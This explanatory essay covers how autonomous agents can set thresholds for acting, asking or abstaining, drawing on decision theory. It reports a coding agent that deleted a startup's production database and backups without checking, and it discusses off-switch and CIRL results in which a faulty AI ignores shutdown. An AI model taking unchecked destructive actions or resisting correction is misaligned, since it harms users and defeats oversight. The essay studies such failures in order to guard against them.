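# Setting thresholds for acting, asking and abstaining when an agent's world model is incomplete

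## How costs set the threshold between acting, asking and abstaining

An autonomous agent is a program that carries out a task by taking its own steps, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. A person may look at the result only afterwards. Before a step with real consequences, the agent can act, ask or abstain. Asking, also called escalating, means first handing the decision, or a question about it, to a person or another trusted source. Abstaining means leaving the step undone without handing it on. The choice usually depends on how the agent's estimated chance of being right compares with the cost of each option. The agent's action threshold is the estimate above which it acts without asking.

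In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job for the startup PocketOS in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, it met an obstacle and tried to clear it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the live production database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that the backups were on the same volume, so one call deleted both. According to Railway's version, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent had found an access token on the user's machine with rights over the whole account, and Railway's programming interface ran the deletion at once. A user who deleted the same volume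 from the dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway later recovered the data.

An agent's world model is whatever it uses to predict the results of its actions. In a language model, it lies in the network's weights and the text in its context, not in a separate component. When the user asked for an explanation, Cursor generated one stating that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. Such explanations are poor evidence of what happened inside the model beforehand, but this one helps separate two kinds of ignorance. If the agent's world model had included a 95% chance that production did not use the volume, the remaining 5% would be a known uncertainty and would lower the agent's estimate of success. If nothing in the world model connected the backups with the volume, that connection would be an omitted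 factor, which is something that affects the outcome but is missing from the model. The agent assigns no probability to an omitted factor, so its estimate would be the same whether or not the backups were on the volume.

*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) draws a similar distinction between ambiguity rejection, where a classifier abstains on cases near the boundary between two classes, and novelty rejection, where it abstains on cases unlike its training data. One medical system mentioned in the paper makes no prediction for patients younger than those in its training data. Novelty rejection will catch some omitted factors, but it would probably have missed the unusual storage layout here, because the command to delete a volume was ordinary and did not show the layout.

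### The cost rule

Let p be the chance that the action turns out right, L the loss if it turns out wrong, c the cost of asking and f the cost of leaving the task undone. A right action costs nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, so the agent should act only if

(1 − p)L < min(c, f), or equivalently p > 1 − min(c, f)/L.

When asking costs less than abstaining, the agent should act only if its probability of being right is above 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of asking and L is the loss from a wrong action. Suppose a question costs 1 unit (a few minutes of an engineer's time) and a wrong deletion costs 50. The threshold is then 1 − 1/50 = 0.98. An agent that is 97% confident the deletion is right should ask, because deleting would cost 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 units on average and asking costs 1.

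The threshold for acting rather than asking depends only on the ratio of the cost of a wrong action to the cost of a question, so the ratio can be calculated from the threshold. A team that lets its agent delete volumes at 90% confidence is treating a wrong deletion as ten times as bad as a question, whether or not it intended to.

The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow worked on machines that read printed characters, which can be distorted by wear and electrical noise. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated reading a character as a problem in statistical decision theory. Each consequence is given a weight in advance, and the machine chooses the decision with the lowest expected risk, which may be to reject the character. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave an optimum rejection rule and a general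 relation between the error rate and the reject rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the 1970 paper with the cost-based model, in which a classifier abstains whenever the expected risk of predicting exceeds the cost of rejecting. If each misreading has a loss of L and each rejection a loss of c, the threshold on the probability of being correct is 1 − c/L.

Lowering the bar slightly lets through cases whose chance of error is close to that of a case at the bar, so the error rate rises by about that chance times the share of cases newly accepted. For example, if moving the bar from 0.98 to 0.97 lets through another 10% of cases, roughly 0.25% of all cases become new errors. If the machine's probabilities were exact, which is a demanding condition, an operator could work out the error rate from the reject counts alone, without checking any answers.

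When Chow's machine rejected or misread a character, it changed nothing in the world, at least not directly. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents recognise when not to act, similarly contrasts agents with question-answering systems, whose worst outcome is a wrong answer. An agent with tools alters its surroundings, sometimes permanently, and may need several calls before it can tell whether a task is feasible. This affects what p should measure, because an agent that makes five correct look-ups and then a wrong deletion has failed. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) deals with models that can stop partway through a chain of reasoning, and it applies the threshold to the chance of eventual success from the current state, not to the correctness of the latest step. The threshold equals the utility of the fallback, which is the cost rule in other units.

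So far we have assumed that the person who answers is always right. If that person errs at a rate e, and the agent then carries out the wrong answer at the same loss L, the expected cost of asking is c + eL. With an error rate of 1%, the cost in the example is 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.5, and the threshold for acting falls to 0.97. In general the threshold is 1 − e − c/L. As L grows, c/L shrinks towards zero and the threshold approaches 1 − e, so the agent never needs to be more reliable than the person it asks. At a loss of 1,000, the threshold is 0.999 if that person is always right and 0.989 if they err 1% of the time.

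Ruggieri and Pugnana describe learning to defer, in which a model learns which cases to pass to a human expert. Its formulas account for the expert's mistakes and can include a penalty for asking even when the expert is right. They also note that experts may have information the model lacks, such as further medical tests. The person's error rate, e, should therefore be measured on the cases the agent would escalate, since their average error rate could be much higher or lower. A tired reviewer who approves everything has the same error rate on those cases as the agent, so asking them doesn't reduce errors.

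Fixing the values of c and f is somewhat artificial, because one is always smaller and an agent that followed the rule strictly would use only two of its three options. In practice, the cost of leaving a task undone depends on whether doing it would have been right. For example, nothing is lost when an agent doesn't delete a volume that should have been kept. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that takes this into account. LookOut read an incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz assigned a utility to each combination of what the program did and what the user wanted. Each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the probability, and the best option is the one whose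 line is highest. As the probability rises, the best option typically changes twice, first from doing nothing to asking and then from asking to acting.

The same thing happens in the deletion example if failing to carry out a right action costs 5, so that abstaining costs 5p on average. The agent should abstain when p is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.98, and act when it is higher. If failing to carry out the action costs only 0.5, asking is never the best choice, and the agent should abstain until p reaches 0.99. An unfinished task in a staging environment looks like the second case.

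Horvitz also let the thresholds vary with circumstances. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on other work, so the threshold for acting rises. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more from inaction. LookOut's users could enter utilities or set the two thresholds by hand, though a hand-set threshold still implies some set of utilities.

### What an answer is worth

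A low probability of being right is not in itself a reason to ask. An agent that must name a temporary file may have only a 60% chance of picking the name its user would prefer. If a wrong name costs 0.1 and asking costs 1, the expected loss from guessing is only 0.04, so the agent should guess. Asking can also be useless when the stakes are high. Suppose a server has hung because of one of two faults, and a restart cures both. Asking an engineer which fault it was would not change the next step.

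In decision theory, the value of information is how much better an agent does, on average, if it learns a fact before it decides. Poole and Mackworth's textbook section *The Value of Information and Control* lists its main properties. It is never negative, because the agent can ignore what it learns. It is zero if the best action is the same whatever the answer. It is also the most utility the agent should give up to learn the fact. In one of their examples, a decision about taking an umbrella has an expected utility of 77 with the existing forecast and 91 with perfect knowledge of the weather, so a better forecast can add at most 14. In another, checking for smoke lowers utility by 20 and doesn't affect the fire, but the best policy still includes checking when there is a report of fire, because the agent can use what it sees to decide whether to call for help.

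With these three options, a perfect answer can save at most what the agent would otherwise lose, which is the smaller of (1 − p)L and f. An unreliable answer saves less and may save nothing. Suppose the agent estimates a 0.995 chance that its action is right, with a loss of 50 if it is wrong and a loss of 20 if the task is left undone. It asks a reviewer who errs 2% of the time, and the reviewer says no. Because nearly all such actions are right, most of this reviewer's refusals are mistakes, and the chance that the action is right is still about 0.8. The average loss is then about 10 from acting and 20 from abstaining. The agent does best to act whether the reviewer says yes or no, so it had no reason to ask.

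Few organisations would want an agent to override refusals on this ground, and with good reason. The calculation treats a refusal as a noisy answer to a question the agent has already framed. But a person may refuse because of something the agent's world model leaves out, and the refusal is then much more informative than the 2% error rate suggests. The agent should use the calculation to decide whether to ask, and follow the answer once it has asked.

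What the agent asks matters too. A PocketOS engineer with the same mistaken picture of the storage might well have said yes to "May I delete this staging volume?", whereas "Does production use this volume?" would at least have sent somebody to look. The agent can also consult documentation instead of a person. Computing quotes the agent's admission that it had not read Railway's documentation on how volumes work across environments. If such a look-up costs 0.05, the threshold for skipping it is 0.999, and the lower the cost of a check, the higher that threshold.

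### Irreversible actions

Irreversibility is a reason for caution beyond the size of the loss. An agent that leaves a volume alone today can still delete it tomorrow, perhaps knowing more, but it can't undo a deletion. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked out the value of keeping such a choice open when deciding whether to develop natural land. The gain from being able to wait and learn is now called quasi-option value.

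The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the value of waiting with a forest that its owner can keep or clear for farming. The value of the crops is known, but the value of the forest is not, since it may hold valuable genetic information. In the example, clearing the forest later yields 140 whatever the forest turns out to be worth, while keeping it yields 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't. An owner who waits to find out can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second.

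The algebra in Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) applies directly to an agent. Let p be the probability that an action is right, w what is lost by delaying it, B the later benefit if it is right, and L the later harm if it is wrong. If the choice is now or never, the agent should act when w + pB > (1 − p)L. If it can wait until it knows whether the action is right, it will collect B when the action is right and avoid L when it is wrong. Acting now then gains it only w, so it should do so only when w > (1 − p)L. With w = 0.2, B = 10 and L = 50, the threshold for p is 0.83 if the choice is now or never and 0.996 if the agent can wait.

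That second figure is 1 − w/L, which is the cost rule with delay as the fallback. The benefit B does not appear in it, so however valuable the task is, its value is no reason to do it now if it can wait. At an estimate of 0.98, an agent that overlooks the chance to wait undervalues leaving the volume alone by (1 − p)L, or one unit. This amount is the quasi-option value.

Irreversible actions can still be justified. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's own statement that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which the decision-maker then weighs against its costs in the usual way. The argument for waiting holds when knowledge arrives independently of the action. If only acting brings the knowledge, the case for some action gets stronger. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of an oil company that has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil. For an agent,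 the counterpart would be a trial on a disposable copy. Delay can also do permanent harm, as the OECD chapter points out about climate policy, so waiting for approval is not cautious when, for example, an intruder is copying customer records.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that, for all-or-nothing choices, the effect cannot exceed the value of information in the whole decision. The OECD chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary values right. For agents too, a bad figure for L will probably do more damage than a missing term for delay. The chapter adds that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved, so waiting helps with an omitted factor only if somebody is likely to notice it in the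 meantime.

System designers can also make actions easier to reverse. Abdelwahab writes that Railway changed its interface after the PocketOS deletion so that every deletion can be reversed for 48 hours. Suppose that people catch 95% of wrong deletions in that time and that restoring the data costs almost nothing. The expected loss from a wrong deletion then falls from 50 to 2.5, and the threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.60. This lets the agent safely do far more without asking, without any improvement in the agent itself.

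### Biased estimates

Everything above takes p as given, but the agent has only an estimate of p. The rule works as intended only if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that things given a 90% chance happen 90% of the time. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove two theorems for an agent that either carries out its own prediction or escalates. With perfect calibration, 1 − c/L is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. If the estimate is instead always off by a constant μ, so that the agent works with p + μ, expected cost rises with the size of μ, whether μ is positive or negative.

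The second theorem holds because the agent escalates when p + μ is below the threshold, which is the same as escalating when p is below the threshold minus μ. A constant bias of μ therefore lowers the effective threshold by μ. An agent that overestimates p by five percentage points and uses a threshold of 0.98 will act whenever p is at least 0.93. At 0.93, the expected loss from acting is 3.5, compared with 1 for asking.

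The theorem does not imply that overestimating and underestimating the chance of success are equally harmful. Suppose an agent's true chances of success are spread evenly between 0.90 and 1, with the costs as before. Overestimating by five points adds about 0.63 to the average cost of a decision. Underestimating by five points makes the agent ask every time, which adds only 0.1. The second figure is smaller because few of the true chances lie above a high threshold, and underestimating those leads at worst to an unnecessary question. When wrong actions have a high cost, underestimating therefore tends to do less harm than overestimating.

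If μ is known, the agent can correct for it by requiring an estimate that exceeds the threshold by μ. This extra distance is called a margin. With a bias of one point, the agent needs an estimate of 0.99 to have a true probability of 0.98. With a bias of five points, it would need 1.03, which is impossible, so it should always ask. A developer can find μ by comparing past estimates with results. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did this for eight language models and found both overestimates and underestimates. They studied a simple setting, with two possible answers per task and fixed, known costs.

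Omitted factors fit this scheme badly because their effect is seldom constant. Suppose that in one case out of fifty the staging volume is also the production volume, that deleting it is then always wrong, and that the agent's world model doesn't include this possibility. When the agent estimates a 0.99 chance that deletion is right, the true chance is 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.97. If the threshold for acting is 0.98, this average bias of two points is enough to make the agent delete when it shouldn't. The bias comes entirely from the one case in fifty where the volume is shared, and a record of a few dozen deletions could easily include no shared volumes.

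Because the backups were on the same volume, a wrong deletion would do far more damage, though the deletion was no more likely to be wrong. If there is one chance in ten that the loss is 1,000 rather than 50, the average loss is 145 and the threshold rises from 0.98 to 0.993. An agent can make that adjustment only if its model includes the possibility of the larger loss. A developer who knows the size of a bias can add a matching margin, and one who knows its source can add the missing fact. It is much less clear what margin to set when the bias comes from factors that neither the agent nor its developer can list.

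## Allowing for factors the model leaves out

Although an agent cannot give a probability to a particular omitted factor, it can reserve some probability for the outcome being decided by something that its world model does not contain. This is the catch-all probability, u. The agent's own estimate p then applies only to the remaining 1 − u of cases. If r is the chance that the action turns out right when an omitted factor decides, then

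true chance of success = (1 − u)p + ur.

With p = 0.995, u = 0.02 and r = 0.5, this gives 0.98 × 0.995 + 0.02 × 0.5, or about 0.985. The agent would still act, because this is above the 0.98 needed when a wrong deletion has a loss of 50 and a question has a loss of 1. In the earlier case of the shared staging volume, u = 0.02 and r = 0.

Solving the formula for p shows that, to meet a threshold t, the agent's estimate has to exceed t by u(t − r)/(1 − u). In the example, this margin is about one percentage point, so the agent needs an estimate of 0.99.

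For high stakes the margin can become impossible to meet. Even if p = 1, the true chance of success is only 1 − u(1 − r), which is 0.99 here. The omitted factors alone then add an expected loss of 0.01L, which exceeds the loss from asking whenever an error is more than 100 times as bad as a question. Above that ratio the agent should always ask, however confident it is within the model. The cut-off is 1/(u(1 − r)), so it depends heavily on r. Setting r = 0.5 assumes that an omitted factor is as likely to leave the action right as to make it wrong. That seems generous for a deletion, since most of what the agent might discover about a volume (somebody still uses it, the only backup is on it) counts against deleting it. With r = 0 the cut-off falls to 50.

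Omitted factors can also change the size of the loss. If an error causes a loss of M when such factors matter and L when they don't, the expected loss from acting is (1 − u)(1 − p)L + u(1 − r)M. With the figures above and L = 50, the expected loss is 0.75 if M is also 50, and about 10 if M is 1,000. An agent that reserves probability for omitted factors but assumes every error causes a loss of L would act in either case, though it should ask when M is 1,000.

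All this assumes that the person who answers can see what the agent misses. A reviewer who misses the same factors will approve the same wrong deletions, at a rate of u(1 − r).

### Estimating the catch-all probability

One way to estimate u comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's wartime work on the German Enigma ciphers. They needed the total probability of everything that had not yet appeared in their samples. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives their estimate in its simplest form, as the number of items seen exactly once divided by the number of observations.

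Suppose a team reviews 500 past deletions and records the factor that decided whether each was right. A few familiar factors, such as whether a running service used the volume, decided most cases, but ten factors each appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that a new factor will decide the next case is 10/500, or 0.02. This is reasonable because exactly ten of the records have a factor that appears in none of the other 499. A record drawn at random therefore has a 2% chance of containing a factor not found in the rest, and the next deletion should bring a new factor about as often. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* applies the method only to "interesting" items, and the team similarly counts only factors that decided an outcome, ignoring novelties that made no difference, such as an unfamiliar volume name.

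The resulting u is correct only if the agent's world model includes every factor in the records, even those seen once. The method also needs observations drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the method in that setting. A move to a new hosting company breaks this condition, and so does an attacker who chooses the cases. Somebody must also be able to tell afterwards what decided each outcome.

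Even when these conditions hold, estimating a small u accurately takes a lot of data. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimator's worst-case squared error between 0.608/n and 0.617/n for n observations. With 500 records, the typical error could be as large as 0.035, which is more than the estimate itself, and reducing it to 0.005 would take about 24,000 records. The error is smaller for most distributions. If the count of ten could easily have been seven or thirteen, the error is nearer 0.006. But the team cannot be sure which error applies, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator of the unseen probability is consistent for every distribution.

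A cruder method is to count past surprises, meaning decisions whose outcome depended on something outside the agent's model at the time. Three surprises in 150 decisions suggest a u of 0.02. Even with no surprises in 150 decisions, u could still be 0.02, because a true rate of 2% would produce such a record about one time in twenty. The team would need about 3,000 decisions without a surprise to have the same assurance that the rate is below 0.1%. This method assumes that people notice surprises and that future work resembles past work. If developers add each newly found factor to the model, the old record will overstate u.

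Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem on a larger scale. The road-vehicle standard SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality) requires the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario to be sufficiently small. According to the review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard provides no metric for the size of the hazardous set and instead suggests 16 methods of evaluating the remaining risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost too much if their distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that many very rare hazards together make up much of the risk. Fixing one of them then barely reduces the total. Other branches of engineering have compared early risk estimates with what later happened, which gives a historical ratio of unknown to known risk.

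The agent could also rate its own model. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) proposes that an autonomous system judge its competence on five factors: the outcomes it expects, the quality of its solver, the quality of its model, how well its aims match the user's, and its past experience. The paper shows how to calculate indicators for the first two. Model quality would bear most directly on u, but rating it assumes the agent can tell when its model is missing something. It might be able to if its predictions keep failing. But if its model of storage has fit every volume so far, the agent gets no such sign until it encounters its first shared volume.

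### Unawareness in decision theory

Economists and philosophers study these decisions under the name of unawareness. *Awareness of unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2017) extends expected utility theory to people who anticipate consequences that they cannot yet imagine. It adds "none of the above" to the list of possible consequences. For example, two medications that can each succeed or fail give four possible states of the world. With the extra consequence, each medication has three possible outcomes, which gives nine states. Karni and Vierø prove that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if every state had a probability and every consequence, including "none of the above", had a utility. The utility of "none of the above" can be high or low, depending on whether the person finds the unknown exciting or frightening. For an agent, the probability corresponds to u, and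 the utility corresponds to r and M combined.

In the theory's main example, one medication has been in use for some time and the other is newly approved and did better in tests. A patient may bet that the new one is more likely to succeed and still take the old one because the new one might have side effects that nobody has seen yet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 1 and failure 0. The old medication succeeds 80% of the time. The new one succeeds 85% of the time, fails 10% of the time and has an unknown consequence 5% of the time. The patient should prefer the old one if the unknown consequence is worth less than −1, meaning it would do more harm than a cure does good. The theory lets u differ between actions, so a command that the agent has run a thousand times should not have the same u as one it has never tried.

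The theory does not determine the value of u, even after a discovery. Karni and Vierø point out that each newly explored region of the Earth left less to explore, whereas the discovery of atoms and of the structure of DNA made people think they knew less than they had supposed. Their model allows the sense of ignorance to shrink, grow or stay the same. A team that finds its first shared volume could reasonably conclude either that one fewer surprise remains or that it understood its storage less well than it had thought.

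Some philosophers doubt that a catch-all makes sense. To define "every other way the world might be", an agent would need a complete set of possibilities from which to subtract the ones it knows, and it has no such set. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson accept this objection but defend a more modest "subjective catch-all", which stands for whatever the agent suspects it has left out. They argue that it differs only in degree from vague propositions that people use all the time. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work can give a probability to "some unusual road incident" without listing specific incidents such as collisions and swooping magpies. They suggest taking the catch-all seriously in new situations and in those more complex than the level at which overlooked possibilities have surprised the agent before.

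Another objection is that a catch-all predicts nothing definite, while Bayes' rule revises the probability of a hypothesis according to how strongly it predicted what then happened. Suppose an agent with u = 0.02 sees an odd log entry to which its known models gave a probability of 0.001. If the catch-all is taken to have given the same entry a probability of 0.01, u jumps to about 17%. If it is taken to have given 0.0001, u drops to 0.2%. The hypothesis "something else" provides no reason to prefer either figure. Karni and Vierø quote the statistician Sandy Zabell on the moment when an unsuspected phenomenon appears: "there are no old beliefs for the new to cohere with." Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, attribute the difficulty to the agent being smaller than the world it is part of. It cannot store an accurate, detailed model of that world, so the truth is not among the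 hypotheses its Bayesian reasoning considers.

Karni and Vierø's axioms offer a partial solution. They require that when an agent discovers a new consequence, the states it could already describe keep their relative probabilities and only their total probability changes. Steele and Stefánsson deny that this holds in general. For example, you might think that your partner and a friend are either having an affair or just close. If it then occurs to you that they may have been meeting to plan a surprise party, the affair becomes less likely relative to friendship, although you had already considered both possibilities. An agent should therefore reconsider p as well as u after a surprise.

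The objection about learning is a good reason not to have the agent update the catch-all as it works, as it would any other hypothesis. The objection is much weaker when developers estimate u from a record of many decisions and revise it as the record grows, because that estimate doesn't depend on what the catch-all predicts. Without a usable record, a planner can leave out u and guard against the worst model it considers plausible.

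### Doubt calculated inside the model

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that, under some conditions, an agent with suitable uncertainty can work out for itself when to ask. In the game, a robot may take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action to a human, who can allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it is uncertain how good the action is. If the human approves exactly those actions that benefit them, proposing is never worse for the robot than its other options. It is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

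*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example by Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. An assistant, Rob, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Asking is worth 18, because Alice will say yes 60% of the time and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If Rob believes the value lies between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5, so the gain from asking shrinks from 8 to 0.5. If he believes it lies between 10 and 90, the gain is zero, even if Alice hates the hotel, because the calculation uses only Rob's beliefs.

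The gain from asking is smallest when the agent is most confident, whether or not that confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain falls to zero as the robot's uncertainty does, and that a robot certain of the human's preferences will defer only to a perfectly rational human. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. By the same reasoning, an agent that is confidently wrong about an experienced engineer would not defer to the engineer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that, with a human of limited rationality, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

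A small chance of misunderstanding the answer has a similar effect. In Neth's example, with values between −10 and 90, asking stops being worthwhile for Rob, the assistant, once he thinks he would confuse yes and no more than about 1.2% of the time. Neth also qualifies the textbook result that free information never has negative value. The result applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs correctly, but agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes prefer not to know.

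*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what happens when the model contains a mistake. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the off-switch game.) In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the system values the risky action at 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever the human says, since both figures are above 1. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of all games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the human can make up in the others. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help. The faulty system is unsure which of the two cases it is in but has no doubt about the sign, so it calculates that obeying would be a mistake.

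If the system is instead hard-coded to obey the shutdown command, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown. This yields 1 when the system works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. The gain disappears again if the faulty system can reach its goal by a path where the command is unavailable. Carey considers rewarding the system for shutting down, but a large enough reward makes it shut down even when it works properly.

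Carey examines a proposal in which the system follows human suggestions for a trial period, checks how well its model predicted them, and defers permanently if the predictions were poor. His counterexample is a system whose model treats two different actions as one. The human always chooses the better action, the system counts all its predictions as correct, and after the trial it always performs the worse action. An agent that does not distinguish a shared volume from a separate one could pass a test of its own model in the same way.

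In the Alignment Forum discussion *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, one response to Carey is that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. That is true, and Carey's case rests on the difference. If an agent defers because of its beliefs, its whole prior and reward function must be right, whereas a small override module depends on only a little code, which people may be able to verify. A fixed u can work in the same way if the check that applies it runs outside the agent's reasoning and the agent cannot lower the value. The loss L must also come from outside the agent's reasoning. The PocketOS agent took the volume for a staging volume and would have estimated the loss on that basis, so a developer would do better to set one loss for all volume deletions. Carey's point about alternative paths also applies, because the check is useless if the agent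 can delete the volume through a command that the check does not cover.

### Unknown consequences of doing nothing

So far u has counted only against acting. But omitted factors can make inaction worse as well, and if they are equally bad for both, they give no reason to hold back. Let A be the average cost of acting when an omitted factor decides, B the average cost of abstaining in the same cases, and f the cost of abstaining in the others. Acting is then better when

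(1 − u)[f − (1 − p)L] > u(A − B).

If A and B are equal, u drops out and the agent should follow its model. Suppose p = 0.995, L = 50, f = 0.5 and u = 0.02. The model favours acting by 0.25, and omitted factors reverse this only if they hurt acting by at least 12 units more than they hurt abstaining.

Steele and Stefánsson's treatment of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by scattering reflective particles in the stratosphere, has the same structure. A policy-maker might favour geoengineering under every contingency they can describe and still reject it because of contingencies they can't describe. Rejecting it is consistent with maximising expected utility only if the unknown contingencies are sufficiently worse with geoengineering than without it. The possibility of unforeseen effects is not enough, because an unmodified, warming climate may have them too.

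There are two main reasons to expect A to exceed B. First, A includes irreversible losses, while most of B is harm from delay. Second, the existing state of affairs has already been tested. If a volume has sat untouched for 1,000 days without trouble, leaving it for one more day will probably be harmless, whatever the agent doesn't know about it, but nobody has tested deleting it. The patient who stays with the old medication reasons in this way. Asking is also better than abstaining in one respect, because the person asked may know about the omitted factor, whether it favours acting or not.

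Both reasons have exceptions. Inaction can also be irreversible, as when a provider is about to purge the last recoverable copy of a database. The 1,000 quiet days are also poor evidence if conditions are changing, as when a disk is nearly full. And a long record includes only the harms people could notice. Steele and Stefánsson describe Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904, when some people considered imported coal a viable alternative. Coal was Europe's most common energy source and had been used for generations. The decision-makers did not consider its effect on the climate, an omitted factor that counted against the familiar option.

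Doing nothing is sometimes the less familiar option. If an agent has rotated a server's logs every night for two years, skipping a night is the untested choice and should get the larger catch-all probability, u. The agent should therefore set u for each option according to that option's record, including the option of leaving things alone. For an unprecedented deletion of a long-stable volume, the records clearly favour leaving the volume alone. When a service is failing in a way that nobody has seen before, neither acting nor waiting has a useful record, so u gives the agent little reason to prefer waiting. If someone who knows the service can answer in time, the agent still has a reason to ask.

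## Selective prediction and the limits of its guarantees

A team can also set a threshold without estimating a catch-all probability. The team records what the agent would do in many cases, has people check whether each action was right, and measures how often the agent was wrong when it was confident. Errors count whether they came from a known uncertainty or an omitted factor, so the team doesn't have to find the cause.

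This approach is called selective prediction, and it has three parts. A predictor produces an answer for each case, such as "delete this volume". A confidence score ranks the answers from least to most likely to be right. A cut-off determines which answers the system gives. Below the cut-off, the system abstains or, if it is an agent, asks. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers. Selective risk is its average loss on those cases, which is the error rate if all errors count equally.

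The numbers below are invented. They describe 1,000 proposed deletions that people have checked.

| Cut-off | Deletions accepted | Coverage | Wrong deletions | Error rate on accepted deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% | 50 | 5.0% |
| 0.80 | 900 | 90% | 27 | 3.0% |
| 0.90 | 800 | 80% | 12 | 1.5% |
| 0.95 | 700 | 70% | 3 | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 600 | 60% | 0 | 0% |

According to Ruggieri and Pugnana, an operator can choose a row either by fixing the highest acceptable error rate and maximising coverage, or by fixing the coverage and minimising the error rate. With an error limit of 2%, the first method gives a cut-off of 0.90.

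The cost rule, which goes back to Chow, would be stricter, because a limit on the average error rate allows many easy cases to offset a few bad ones. Lowering the cut-off from 0.95 to 0.90 allows another 100 deletions, nine of them wrong. At the earlier costs of 50 for a wrong deletion and 1 for a question, those errors cost 450, while asking about all 100 would cost 100. Even the 100 deletions between 0.95 and 0.99 include three errors, which cost 150. The agent should therefore ask about anything below 0.99.

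The error rate is still a popular target because using it doesn't require stating costs. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an automated driving system that hands control back to the driver, where meaningful costs are hard to set.

The score also doesn't need to be calibrated, as long as it puts the cases in the right order. In the example the agent is right 95% of the time, so a perfect ranking would let it accept 950 deletions without an error, not 600. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace such shortfalls to several sources, including noisy data, weak models and poor ranking. They show that rescaling the scores, the usual way to repair calibration, does little to close the gap because it rarely changes their order. Rescaling can't help with an omitted factor,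 because that factor has no effect on the score.

### From a clean record to a guarantee

The 600 highest-scoring deletions include no errors, but the true error rate at that cut-off may not be zero. Call it b. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − b)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the b that solves

(1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05.

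Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − b) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small b, ln(1 − b) is close to −b, so b is about 3/n.

Six hundred trials without an error therefore support an upper bound of 0.5% on the error rate. A single error among them raises that bound to about 0.8%. As with the count of surprises, a bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 trials without an error, which would take 25 years for a team that checks ten deletions a month.

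Only accepted cases count towards n, so the team had to check 1,000 deletions to get 600 trials. The trials must also be independent. If one clean-up script made all 600 deletions on nearly identical volumes, the record is closer to one trial than to 600.

When there are some errors, the same method uses the probability of seeing that many or fewer. *SIFT* (2026), which applies this bound to checks on the written reasoning of language models, warns that a normal approximation is only asymptotic, meaning it becomes accurate as the sample grows. With no errors, the textbook normal formula would put the upper limit on the error rate at zero, however few trials there were.

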